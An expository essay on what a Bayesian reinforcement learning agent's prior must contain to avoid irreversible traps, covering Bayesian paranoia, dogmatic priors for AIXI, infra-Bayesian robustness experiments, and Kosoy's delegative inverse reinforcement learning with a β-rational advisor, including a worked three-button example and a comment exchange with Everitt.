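# What a Bayesian Agent's Prior Must Contain for Safe Exploration: Countable Hypothesis Classes and Knowledge of Risky States

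## Why a prior over environments cannot make exploration safe by itself

A reinforcement learning agent learns by taking actions and observing what follows, including rewards. When it tries an unfamiliar action, it may enter a state from which it can't recover. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward from everything the agent has done and seen so far, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Bayesian agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with several hypotheses about this and gives each a probability. It may be able to avoid fatal states only if those probabilities already single them out, or it may be enough that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

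Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a pair of environments to show that no learning algorithm can do well in every environment, even when there are only two candidates. Both environments offer the same two actions, a and b. In the first, the agent earns a reward of 1 every round as long as it takes a. The first time it takes b, it moves permanently to a state where every action earns 0. In the second environment, the roles of a and b are swapped.

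Before its first move the agent has observed nothing, so the move cannot depend on which environment it is in. Suppose it takes a with probability q. It then loses all future reward with probability 1 - q in the first environment and q in the second. Regret is the value an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent makes no further mistakes after surviving the first round, its regret is 1 - q in one environment and q in the other, and the larger of these is at least 1/2. (An agent that collects one round's reward before entering the fatal state loses slightly less, but one round is a vanishing share of a long future.) The fatal state is a trap, rather than just a serious mistake, because the loss does not shrink with a longer planning scale, which is roughly the number of rounds ahead that the agent cares about.

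A prior, the set of probabilities the agent gives its hypotheses before it observes anything, only shifts regret from one environment to the other. Suppose the prior gives the first environment probability p > 1/2. The Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its prior, then takes a. Its expected regret is 1 - p, but its regret in the second environment is 1. If p is exactly 1/2, every choice of q has an expected regret of 1/2. To bring expected regret down to 0.01, the prior must give one of the two environments probability 0.99, and such a prior already includes the knowledge of which action is fatal.

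A class of environments is countable if one can list its members as first, second, third and so on, whether or not the list ends. This class has only two members, so it is countable. Both can have positive prior probability, and the true environment is one of them, so countability alone doesn't guarantee safety. The post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* presents the same pair as a choice between Heaven and Hell, and uses it as the standard example of a class that is not learnable. A class is learnable if a single family of policies, indexed by the planning scale, has regret that goes to zero in every member. The post describes the right behaviour in environments that may contain traps as a big open question, which neither classical learning theory nor its infra-Bayesian extension answers.

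Regret also depends on whether the uncertainty is in the prior or in the environment itself. If a fair coin inside the environment decides whether a or b is fatal, the two environments become one. No policy can average more than 1/2 in it, so a policy that picks either action at once has zero regret, and by the formal definition the environment contains no trap. The agent still dies half the time, so a theorem that guarantees low regret does not necessarily guarantee survival.

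### Gambling, waiting and Bayesian paranoia

So far the agent has had to choose between a and b. We now add a third action, waiting, which gives a constant reward c each round and no information about a or b. The prior stays at 50:50.

Taking a or b at once gives a reward of 1 for ever or 0 for ever with equal probability, so its expected value is 1/2. Waiting for ever is worth c. Waiting for a while and then gambling is worth a weighted average of c and 1/2, so it never beats the better of the two. If c is 0.4, the Bayes-optimal agent gambles in the first round and dies half the time. If c is 0.6, it waits. Waiting reveals nothing, so the agent's probabilities never change and it waits for ever. It survives, but it never finds out which environment it is in and has a regret of 0.4 in both.

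The danger is the same in both cases. Only the reward for waiting differs, and the change between 0.4 and 0.6 determines whether the agent risks its life. Both choices are rational by Bayesian standards because each maximises expected reward given the agent's beliefs.

The case of c = 0.6 is a mild form of Bayesian paranoia, in which the agent never tries a harmless action because its prior gives too much weight to the action being disastrous. Even a small probability of disaster can be enough. Suppose a familiar routine gives a reward of 0.9 per round, and an untried action would give 1 per round forever if harmless and 0 forever if fatal. The expected reward per round from trying the action is one minus the probability of disaster, so the agent refuses if that probability exceeds 0.1. If the action is in fact safe, the agent never learns this, because it would have to take the action to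 find out.

A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring in environments where nothing is fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with countably infinitely many hypotheses. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Under hypothesis number i, action 1 gives 0 before round i and 1 from round i onwards; under one further hypothesis, it always gives 0. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to that last hypothesis and spreads the rest over the numbered ones, so each has positive probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, which means that each round's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous round's, trying action 1 in round 0 and switching to action 0 if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying, so the agent must explore early on. But if it tries action 1 in round 100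 and gets 0, the hypothesis that action 1 never gives a reward then has a probability of about 102/103. The expected value of one more try is at most about 0.455 and stays below 0.5 in every later round, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts giving 1 in round 150, the agent misses the change and gets half the reward it could have had from then on.

In that example, each try forfeits a single reward of 1/2, so an agent with a longer planning horizon gives up later. But when an action might lead to a trap, the potential loss grows with the horizon, so a longer horizon gives the agent more reason not to investigate.

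### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a suitable prior can keep a Bayes-optimal agent following almost any policy. The agent is AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner that Hutter introduced in 2000. It takes the Bayes-optimal action under a universal prior, which gives positive probability to every environment in a countable class that includes all the computable ones.

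The construction begins with any universal prior; write M for the mixture of environments it produces, and let π be the computable policy the agent is to obey. Leike and Hutter then define one more environment, D. As long as the agent acts as π would, D produces observations and rewards exactly as M does. After the first deviation D pays 0 for ever, a state they refer to as hell. The new prior corresponds to the mixture

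M' = (1/2) D + (ε/2) M,

where ε is a small positive number. Because M is still in there with positive weight, M' still gives every environment in the class a positive probability. It excludes nothing.

While the agent obeys π, D and M make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other, and D's normalised weight stays at 1/(1 + ε). A deviation earns nothing if D is true and at most 1 if M is true, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as the value M predicts for π exceeds ε, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that deviation leads to hell, and it obeys whenever it expects obedience to bring more than a hundredth of the maximum reward. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2015), a set of lecture slides from the same year, illustrates this with a policy whose whole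 program is a loop that does nothing, so AIXI with the matching prior also does nothing.

"Almost any policy" needs two qualifications. The policy π must be computable unless the agent has a finite lifetime, in which case the result covers every policy. The agent also stops following π once it expects almost no reward from doing so, since it then has little to lose by deviating. Even so, Leike and Hutter show that for any computable π and any margin, there is a prior under which AIXI's value, measured from the start, stays within that margin of π's value in every environment, computable or not.

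*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to classes that do not contain the mixture M itself. It pairs every environment in the class with a twin that behaves identically under π and leads to hell after any deviation, then gives each twin far more weight than the original. The paranoia therefore comes from twins across the whole class rather than from one strange hypothesis.

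It seems unlikely that anyone would choose such a prior on purpose, but the theory has no obvious test for rejecting it. In pure prediction, swapping one universal prior for another changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because the data keep coming and rule out the bad hypotheses. Leike and Hutter argue that no such result can hold for AIXI. An acting agent sees only the consequences of what it does, so a false belief about an action it never takes can last forever.

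In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online discussion of the theorem, one participant proposed adding a phase of pure learning instead of searching for a single correct prior. During that phase, a human operator overrides the agent's outputs and forces it to try various actions, so that it can learn that they don't lead to hell. This would work if the hells were all imaginary. If some are real, the operator must supply the knowledge that the prior lacks about which actions not to force.

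### Exploring enough to be sure

Leike and Hutter also mention adding a component to AIXI that makes it explore. This removes the paranoia, but it also exposes the agent to every danger it had avoided out of paranoia, whether or not the paranoia was justified. Cohen and colleagues have a theorem about the consequences of such exploration.

The theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value still available goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, the gap goes to zero on average over time. Both standards are lenient because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. In the two-environment example, the agent meets both standards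 whichever button it presses.

For the strong version, if the true environment satisfies what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, then for any event E, such as "the agent gets destroyed", with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which running a fixed computable routine for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated when destruction becomes inaccessible, arguing that an advanced agent in the real world that has lost every means of destroying itself must have lost a great deal else.

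The No Heaven Assumption restricts only the true environment, where no course of action may have a value approaching the maximum of 1. Maximal rewards can recur, as long as they do not fill nearly all of the horizon the agent cares about. If they could, an agent might find them and reasonably stop exploring.

The proof has two steps. The first is a lemma to the effect that the agent tries everything, infinitely often. Suppose, for contradiction, that in some recurring situation the agent carries out a certain routine only finitely many times, say six. Consider an alternative environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the routine has run for the seventh time, and from then on pays the maximum reward for ever. This alternative is computable, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in it too. Yet an agent that never completes the seventh run sees the same things with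 the same probabilities in both environments. In the alternative one it stands, over and over, a single step from a value of 1, while by the No Heaven Assumption its own value stays below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. (For routines of several steps, Cohen and colleagues build the argument up one step at a time by induction.)

The second step bounds the agent's chance of survival. If destruction stays accessible, some routine causes it with probability at least ε each time, and by the lemma the agent carries out that routine infinitely often. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 - ε) to the power n, which goes to zero as n grows. If each attempt kills the agent with probability 0.01, its chance of surviving 500 of them is less than one per cent. The same argument works for weakly optimal agents, except that destruction may remain possible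 on occasions whose frequency falls to zero.

Three known designs meet one of the two standards. One uses Thompson sampling, which means it repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to gain enough information. The lemma holds for all three even without the No Heaven Assumption. Cohen and colleagues also ran them on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and they explored until they fell into one. Their prior gave every cell a one-in-four chance of holding a trap, so they knew traps were possible but not where they were. An agent that left its exploring to a mentor did better.

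The theorem sets no time limit, so an agent could flourish for a million years before being destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" also covers harmless cases: if somebody permanently fences off every cliff, falling becomes inaccessible, which satisfies the theorem. Still, the demand for optimality in every computable environment is hard to accept. The agent has to allow for an environment in which jumping off the roof a seventh time leads to paradise, a possibility it cannot settle without jumping, however unlikely it seems. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring altogether, and Cohen and colleagues find that reasonable in light of the theorem. Whether it is reasonable in a given case depends on whether the untested action was in fact dangerous, which brings the argument back to the prior.

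### Replacing the prior's weights with a worst case

If the problem is the exact weight the agent puts on danger, one might try removing the weight. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for cases in which an agent has no good grounds for a precise probability. The agent keeps several hypotheses, evaluates each action under the least favourable of them, and picks the one with the best worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* and tested it on what they call a trap bandit.

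The agent chooses between two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. Each world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of -1000. The reported figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 0.01 chance of catastrophe on each pull of that arm. The classical Bayesian agents started with a prior probability of either 0.99 or 0.01 that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability, but treated "safe" and "risky" as separate families of hypotheses and prepared for the worse one. It learned about the two arms in the ordinary Bayesian way. Regret is summed over the run in units of reward, not scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

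| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior on "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
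| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When nearly all worlds are risky, a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior does exactly as well as the robust one. With the wrong prior, it keeps pulling the trapped arm. At a 1% risk per pull, the probability of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is about 0.63, close to the 0.65 in the table, so the misinformed agent seems to have learned about the trap mostly by setting it off.

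The last three rows show how much regret robustness adds. Where 99 worlds in 100 are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent has a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian. Each wrong pull in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the robust agent took the worse arm in about 99 rounds out of 100. It avoided every catastrophe, while the Bayesian agents met one at a rate of 0.015. But even adding some 600 units of regret for the greedy agent in the one world in a hundred that is risky raises its average by only about 6. The robust agent's design has reintroduced Bayesian paranoia.

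Aryal and colleagues also tested only two priors, which are far apart: they give "risky" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. Once an agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, that arm has an expected reward per pull of 0.7 in a safe world and about -9.3 in a risky one, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. An agent that maximises expected reward should therefore avoid that arm whenever the probability of "risky" is above roughly 0.04. Most priors chosen without much thought would exceed that threshold.

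Two features of the experiment seem more relevant to what a prior must contain than which agent won. First, the catastrophe is a single large loss, after which the run continues and the agent can learn from it, so it is not a trap in the strict sense. Second, the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses already included that there might be a catastrophe, how bad it would be, and that it would be on the arm with the higher reward. Worst-case reasoning spared the agent from estimating how likely the catastrophe was.

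### How standard theory avoids the problem

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning never meet any of this, because they assume it away, and they do so in one of two ways.

One assumption is that the agent can recover from every mistake. In an ergodic environment, as Cohen and colleagues use the word, the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 if it follows a suitable policy. Exploration then takes a limited number of rounds, which become a negligible share of the total as the planning scale grows. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states the corresponding result that a class of environments is learnable if each has finitely many hidden states and the agent can always reach every state from every other. Its rule of thumb is that a class is learnable if no short-lived mistake does too much harm in any of its members. The two-environment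 example fails that test at the first move.

The other way is to divide time into episodes. In one variant, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, so a fatal error ruins at most one episode. In another, nothing resets, but each episode's regret is measured from the state the agent is in when the episode begins. An agent that enters a trap in episode three incurs no regret for it in episode four, because no policy could do better from inside the trap. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense, over sufficiently general classes, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

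Both assumptions are harmless where they hold; a game program, for example, can lose a million games without lasting harm. Kosoy's counterexamples are a spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, when no simulation captures enough of the real task to train the algorithm beforehand. Cohen and colleagues note that a statistical algorithm that assumes bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, whereas an algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail completely when one is not, because its design ignores irreversible failure.

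They also note that people sometimes arrange for the assumption to hold. Parents try to make a small child's surroundings nearly safe to explore, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. The child can explore without knowing the dangers only because the parents know them. Kosoy likewise concludes that machines cannot avoid the need for prior knowledge of the environment, and that for any task a person can do, somebody already has that knowledge. A designer can write it out as a formal specification, which is difficult when the knowledge is complex and partly intuitive, or let the agent learn with a human in the loop.

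## How an advisor's choices replace a list of risky states

Suppose the agent choosing between a and b in the two environments above can also let an advisor choose the action for one round and watch what the advisor does. The advisor knows which action is fatal but takes it by mistake once in a thousand times. An agent that asks in the first round and copies the advisor's choice from then on dies only if the advisor slips, so its regret is 0.001 in both environments. Without an advisor, the larger of the two regrets was at least 1/2. The agent's prior can still be 50:50. (An advisor who is as ignorant as the agent and picks at random brings the regret back to 1/2.)

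*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) proves a theorem that extends this idea from two environments to any countable set of hypotheses. A reader asked Kosoy whether the agent's prior would then have to contain information about which states are risky. That could mean that the prior puts nearly all its weight on hypotheses that agree about which states are risky. It could also mean only that the prior includes a correct description of the environment, including its traps, among the incorrect ones. Or it could mean that the prior includes a link between danger and something the agent can safely observe, such as the advisor's choices. In the example above, the agent's prior includes the true environment and a link between the advisor's choice and the fatal action, but it doesn't favour a over b.

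### What the agent observes

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from how they behave. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines a version of it as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't initially know what that reward is. Kosoy's setting, DIRL, is a special case of this game. The advisor knows both the environment and the reward function, while the agent knows neither and doesn't see its rewards as it acts.

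In every round, the agent either takes an action itself or delegates to the advisor. If it delegates, the advisor picks an action, the environment responds, and the agent sees both the action and the response. A hypothesis must therefore specify how the environment behaves, what the rewards are, and how likely the advisor is to choose each action after each history.

Suppose the agent delegates after history h, the advisor takes action b, and observation o follows. The agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis k by

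α_k(b | h) × μ_k(o | h, b)

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here α_k(b | h) is the probability that the advisor takes b if hypothesis k is true, and μ_k(o | h, b) is the probability that o then follows. If the agent acts on its own, only the second factor applies.

The first factor lets the agent learn about a trap without entering it. A competent advisor would almost never take b if it were fatal, so when the advisor takes b, any hypothesis in which b is fatal loses nearly all its probability. The same factor is the agent's only evidence about rewards. For example, an agent that sorts parcels may see where a parcel lands equally well for every bin, but it can learn which bin is right only from the advisor's habits.

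Skalse and Abate describe a central difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning: several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so behaviour does not fully determine the reward function. This does little harm in DIRL, because the agent only needs actions nearly as good as the best ones. If two reward functions recommend the same action in every situation, the agent can take that action without knowing which function is right.

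### How rational the advisor has to be

In Kosoy's setup, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility is a weighted average of its rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The reward of round n has a weight proportional to e^(-n/t), where t is the planning scale. Let V(h) be the value of the best possible continuation after history h, and let Q(h, a) be the value of taking action a after h and then continuing in the best possible way. The loss from taking a is V(h) - Q(h, a).

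An advisor is strictly β-rational if, after every history h and for every action a,

α(a | h) ≤ exp(-β [V(h) - Q(h, a)]) × max α(a' | h),

where the maximum runs over all actions a'. An action that gives up a share L of the value can thus be at most exp(-βL) times as likely as the advisor's most likely action. If β is 100, an action with a loss of 0.01 can be about 0.37 times as likely as the favourite. For a loss of 0.1 the limit is about 0.00005, and for a loss of 1 it is about 4 × 10^(-44). The advisor may make cheap mistakes all the time, but expensive ones have to be extremely rare.

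The formula only sets an upper limit. An advisor who never errs satisfies it for every β, and so does a soft maximiser, which picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). But the formula also requires the advisor's most likely action to be optimal, because any suboptimal action must be strictly less likely than the most likely one. Looking back three months later, Kosoy (2017) calls this "a rather strong assumption" in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*.

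The theorem applies to a countable set of hypotheses in which each hypothesis's advisor is β(t)-rational for that hypothesis's own environment and rewards. If the ratio of β(t) to t^(2/3) goes to infinity, the set is learnable in the same sense as before. By a general property of countable classes, any Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives every hypothesis positive probability then has regret that goes to zero in each of them. The theorem allows environments with infinitely many states and mistakes the agent can't undo.

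(The full theorem also allows for situations in which the advisor has become corrupted and its choices no longer mean anything. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, a follow-up from November 2017, treats corruption differently but requires the same growth of β.)

The growth condition is much more demanding when the environment has traps. Suppose first that there are no traps, that each reward depends only on the latest action and observation, and that the advisor is about 2.7 times as likely to take an action with reward 1 as one with reward 0, whatever the value of t. One round's reward is roughly a fraction 1/t of the total value, so this fixed preference corresponds to a β of about t. That is well above t^(2/3), and as Kosoy notes, such an advisor is more rational than the theorem requires. Entering a trap, however, can remove nearly all the value however large t is, so the advisor's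 probability of entering one must be at most about exp(-β(t)), which shrinks faster than any power of t.

### When the agent asks

To prove the theorem, Kosoy writes down an explicit policy for a finite set of N hypotheses that start with equal probabilities. In each round, the agent works out the loss from every action under every hypothesis, then averages over the hypotheses using their current probabilities. If at least one action has an expected loss below

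β(t)^(-1) t^(-1/3),

the agent takes the action with the smallest expected loss. If no action does, it delegates.

Whenever the agent asks the advisor under this rule, it can expect to learn something from the advisor's choice. Otherwise it could keep asking forever without learning anything, and the rule would be useless. The agent asks when every action has an expected loss above the threshold. The right action must then differ between hypotheses, because an action that was right under all of them would have a low expected loss. Under each hypothesis the advisor mostly does the right thing, so hypotheses with different right actions also predict different choices by the advisor.

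In Kosoy's proof, each delegation is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, by at least a constant times t^(-2/3). This entropy starts at ln N and cannot fall below zero, so the expected number of delegations over the entire run is at most a constant times t^(2/3).

The policy also sets a hypothesis's probability to zero once it falls below t^(-1/3). Without this rule, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a hundred thousand can push an action's expected loss above the threshold if it predicts disaster from that action, even though the agent would learn very little on average by asking about it. The policy may discard the true hypothesis this way, but the probability of ever doing so is at most (N - 1) t^(-1/3), which goes to zero as t grows.

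The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two kinds of loss. Replace the threshold with β^(-1) t^(-s), where s is still to be chosen.

When the agent acts alone, it loses less than the threshold, β^(-1) t^(-s), in each round. About t rounds matter, so the total loss from acting alone is at most about t^(1-s)/β.

When the agent delegates to the advisor, it loses value because the advisor is imperfect. The advisor takes an action with loss L with probability at most exp(-βL), so that action adds at most L exp(-βL) to the expected loss. This bound is largest for medium-sized mistakes, because the advisor rarely makes large ones and small ones matter little. Its maximum is 1/(eβ), at L = 1/β. With |A| actions to choose from, one delegation therefore has an expected loss of at most |A|/(eβ). With the new threshold, each delegation reduces the entropy by roughly t^(-2s), so the agent delegates roughly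 t^(2s) times. The total loss from delegating is then t^(2s)/β, up to a constant factor.

A larger s makes the agent more careful when it acts alone but also makes it ask more often. The losses from acting alone and from asking grow at the same rate when 1 - s = 2s, which gives s = 1/3. Both are then proportional to t^(2/3)/β, which goes to zero exactly when β grows faster than t^(2/3).

If β grows at least as fast as t, the total regret, divided by the length of the run, is of order t^(-1/3). Many learning theory papers don't divide regret by the length of the run, which makes the same bound t^(2/3). Kosoy's later post quotes the result in this form.

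### Three buttons and six hypotheses

Kosoy illustrates the theorem with an environment that has three actions. The fatal action makes every later reward 0. The worthless action gives a reward of 0 for the round and has no other effect. The good action gives a reward of 1 for the round. If the actions are three buttons A, B and C, there are six ways to assign the three roles, and the agent has one hypothesis for each.

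Let each hypothesis have a prior probability of 1/6. Each button is then fatal with probability 1/3, worthless with probability 1/3 and good with probability 1/3. The prior is the same for every button, so it doesn't identify which one to avoid. An agent without an advisor would have a 1/3 chance of dying on its first press. If it survived, it would learn at most that it had survived, because it doesn't see its rewards.

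The numbers in this example are mine, not Kosoy's. Take t = 10^6 and β = t^0.8, which is about 63,000, and suppose the advisor errs as often as the definition allows. The fatal button has a loss of almost 1, so the advisor presses it with a probability of at most e^(-63,000), a decimal that begins with more than 27,000 zeros. The worthless button has a loss of only 10^(-6), one round's reward. The advisor is therefore only exp(0.063), or about 1.065, times as likely to press the good button as the worthless one, so it presses the good one 51.6 per cent of the time and the worthless one 48.4 per cent.

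The agent learns which button is fatal much sooner than it learns which is good. When the advisor first presses A, the two hypotheses in which A is fatal lose practically all their probability. Once the advisor has pressed a second button, which usually takes only a few rounds, the agent knows that the remaining one is fatal. It still has hardly any idea which of the other two is good. After 100 delegations, the good button has an expected lead of about 3 presses, with a standard deviation of 10. After 10^4 delegations, which is t^(2/3), the expected lead is about 315 presses with a standard deviation of 100, so the good button is behind in fewer than one case in a thousand.

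Kosoy's rule lets the agent stop earlier than that. With these numbers the threshold is about 1.6 × 10^(-7), so the agent can act alone once it has ruled out the fatal button and puts the probability that its preferred button is worthless below 16 per cent. That happens when one button leads by 27 presses, which takes about 600 delegations on average. The agent then presses the leading button for ever, with about a 15 per cent chance of having chosen the worthless one. The limit on that probability falls as the planning scale grows, and is 2.5 per cent at t = 10^12, with β again equal to t^0.8.

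The agent eventually does better than its advisor. The advisor collects about 0.52 of the available reward, whereas the agent can expect around 0.85 at t = 10^6 and nearly 1 for very large t. The agent improves on the advisor because it works out which button the advisor prefers and presses only that one, instead of copying the advisor's mistakes as often as the advisor makes them.

The general bounds in the proof are far weaker than these figures. With three actions and six hypotheses, the bound on the expected number of delegations is about 323 × t^(2/3). At a planning scale of t = 10^6, this is 3.2 million, more than the number of rounds the agent cares about. The bound on the average regret over the six hypotheses is about 57 at the same t, although regret cannot exceed 1, and it only drops below 1 at around t = 10^19. These values don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit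 of large t, but the proof gives no useful guarantee for any realistic number of rounds.

The condition on β is also stricter than necessary for this example. Telling the good button from the worthless one takes on the order of (t/β)^2 delegations, and their share of the t rounds shrinks to zero as long as β grows faster than the square root of t. The exponent 2/3 comes from a proof that covers every countable set of hypotheses, including ones where the advisor's mistakes do more harm than losing a single reward.

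### Everitt's questions

In the comments on the post, Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, asked how a soft maximiser could keep the agent out of traps when it takes every action with positive probability. Kosoy agreed that the advisor may enter a trap, but said the probability of this goes to zero as t grows, and gave the three-button environment as an example. Everitt then asked why the agent shouldn't let the advisor choose in every round. Kosoy answered that the agent would lose a large fraction of the value, because the advisor is only guaranteed slightly more than half the reward in the three-button environment. She added that one could penalise the agent for every delegation, and that the proof would need only a simple adjustment.

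An agent that decides for itself when to ask the advisor seems to need some basis for deciding. Everitt asked whether its prior must "incorporate information about which states are potentially risky". Kosoy replied that the theorem makes only two assumptions about the prior. Its support, which is the set of hypotheses with positive probability, must be countable, and in each hypothesis the advisor must be β-rational for some fixed β(t) that grows faster than t^(2/3).

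The six hypotheses support her claim, in that the agent starts with no opinion about which button is fatal and still avoids it. But each hypothesis describes an environment completely, so it specifies which button is fatal. If "potentially risky" means risky under at least one hypothesis, then the prior does contain information about which buttons are potentially risky, and here all of them are. The prior gives no indication of which button is actually fatal, and the advisor supplies that.

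Everitt expected more because the agent would always be better off asking if there were always some probability of a risky action with infinitely negative value. This holds however small the probability and however large the penalty for asking. The agent could then act alone only if its prior completely ruled out danger in some states.

The argument is valid, but its premise is false in Kosoy's setting, where nothing has infinitely negative value. Rewards are bounded, later rewards count for less, and she scales total utility to lie between 0 and 1. Entering a trap therefore lowers utility by at most 1, and a probability p of entering one lowers expected utility by at most p. In the illustration above, the agent will accept a risk of death of up to about 1.6 × 10^(-7) in a single round to avoid asking the advisor. With a longer planning scale, it asks more often in total but in a smaller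 share of the rounds. Without the constant factor, t^(2/3) delegations are 1 per cent of the rounds at t = 10^6 and 0.1 per cent at t = 10^9.

Boundedness alone isn't quite enough to let the policy in the proof stop asking, because the threshold is so low that even very unlikely dangers can exceed it. The policy can stop partly because it also discards hypotheses with probabilities below t^(-1/3). At t = 10^6, it treats any hypothesis with a probability below 1 per cent as impossible, even one that predicts disaster. With six hypotheses, the proof allows up to a 5 per cent chance that the agent discards the true one at some point. This hardly matters for the three buttons, because a few presses give overwhelming evidence about the fatal button, but the proof has to cover cases where it does matter. Someone who thinks no chance of disaster is worth taking would reject the utility function,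 and the theorem would be of no use to them.

In his last comment, Everitt still doubted that the agent could be guaranteed most of the value. He reasoned that the agent avoids traps mainly by delegating to a soft maximiser, which has a positive probability of taking any action whose loss is bounded. Since entering a trap has a bounded loss, he concluded that the agent enters traps with positive probability and that its regret must grow linearly with time.

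Kosoy replied that he was thinking of regret in what she calls an anytime setting, where one fixed policy runs for longer and longer. If such a policy has a probability p of entering a trap, it loses at least about pT over T rounds, which is indeed linear in T. With p = 0.01, it loses 1 per cent of the reward whether it runs for a million rounds or a billion. In DIRL, both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on t. The probability of a trap is then p(t), which goes to zero, so p(t) × t grows more slowly than t. If p(t) were t^(-1/3), for example, the loss would be 1 per cent over a million rounds but only 0.1 per cent over a billion. She added that the choice between gradual discounting and a sharp cut-off at t makes no essential difference.

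Letting policies depend on t matters even when nothing is dangerous. Suppose an agent can wait for n rounds, press a button, and then receive a reward of 1 - 1/n in every round after that. A fixed policy must eventually press the button or earn nothing. If it presses after 100 rounds, it loses 1 per cent of the reward for ever compared with agents that waited much longer, so its regret is linear. A family of policies that wait for about √t rounds loses only about 2/√t of the reward. The agent knows this environment completely, which is why Kosoy counts every class with a single member as learnable, even where no fixed policy has sublinear regret.

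This answers Everitt's objection but limits the theorem's guarantee, because the designer has to choose t in advance. If an agent built for a million rounds runs for a billion, the theorem doesn't cover the later rounds, and any chance it had of ending up in a trap remains a fixed share of the loss. A larger t also requires a more reliable advisor. If β is t^0.8, raising t from 10^6 to 10^9 raises the exponent that limits the advisor's chance of a fatal mistake from about 63,000 to nearly 16 million. A person who occasionally presses the wrong button probably couldn't meet even the first limit.

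### Which knowledge the agent can do without

The prior doesn't need to single out the risky states. This is already true when the three buttons have equal probabilities, but the dogmatic prior described earlier, which assigns 99 per cent probability to any departure from π leading to hell, is a harder test. Suppose the agent has an advisor who is β-rational under every hypothesis. If hell is real, the advisor will keep to π, so the agent expects little risk from asking even while it believes in hell. If hell isn't real and π is a bad policy, the advisor will eventually depart from π. If obeying π is worth 0.5 under the hell hypothesis, the probability of such a departure under that hypothesis is at most exp(-β/2), which is about 2 × 10^(-22) when β is 100. Seeing the advisor depart once is therefore enough to overturn the agent's 99 per cent belief in hell.

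Asking the advisor counters paranoia because it is nearly safe under every hypothesis the agent considers, including the paranoid ones. The prior's weights still affect how long learning takes, as Kosoy points out, but they don't change what the agent achieves in the limit as long as they are all positive.

The prior needs to include the true hypothesis, because Kosoy's guarantee assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. A hypothesis in DIRL covers the advisor's behaviour as well as the environment and the rewards, so the prior has to get more right than an ordinary prior over environments does.

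It also needs the link between danger and the advisor's choices, which now supplies most of the knowledge about risky states that the prior no longer holds. Suppose the agent also allows for an advisor who presses A out of habit. This adds two hypotheses in which A is worthless. B is good and C is fatal in the first, and the reverse is true in the second. The advisor presses A in both, so however often the agent asks, it can't learn whether to press B or C. Whatever it does, its regret is at least 1/2 in one of the two hypotheses, just as it was with no advisor. The set is still countable, and every hypothesis in it can have positive probability. The theorem excludes this set only because an advisor who keeps pressing a worthless button isn't β-rational.

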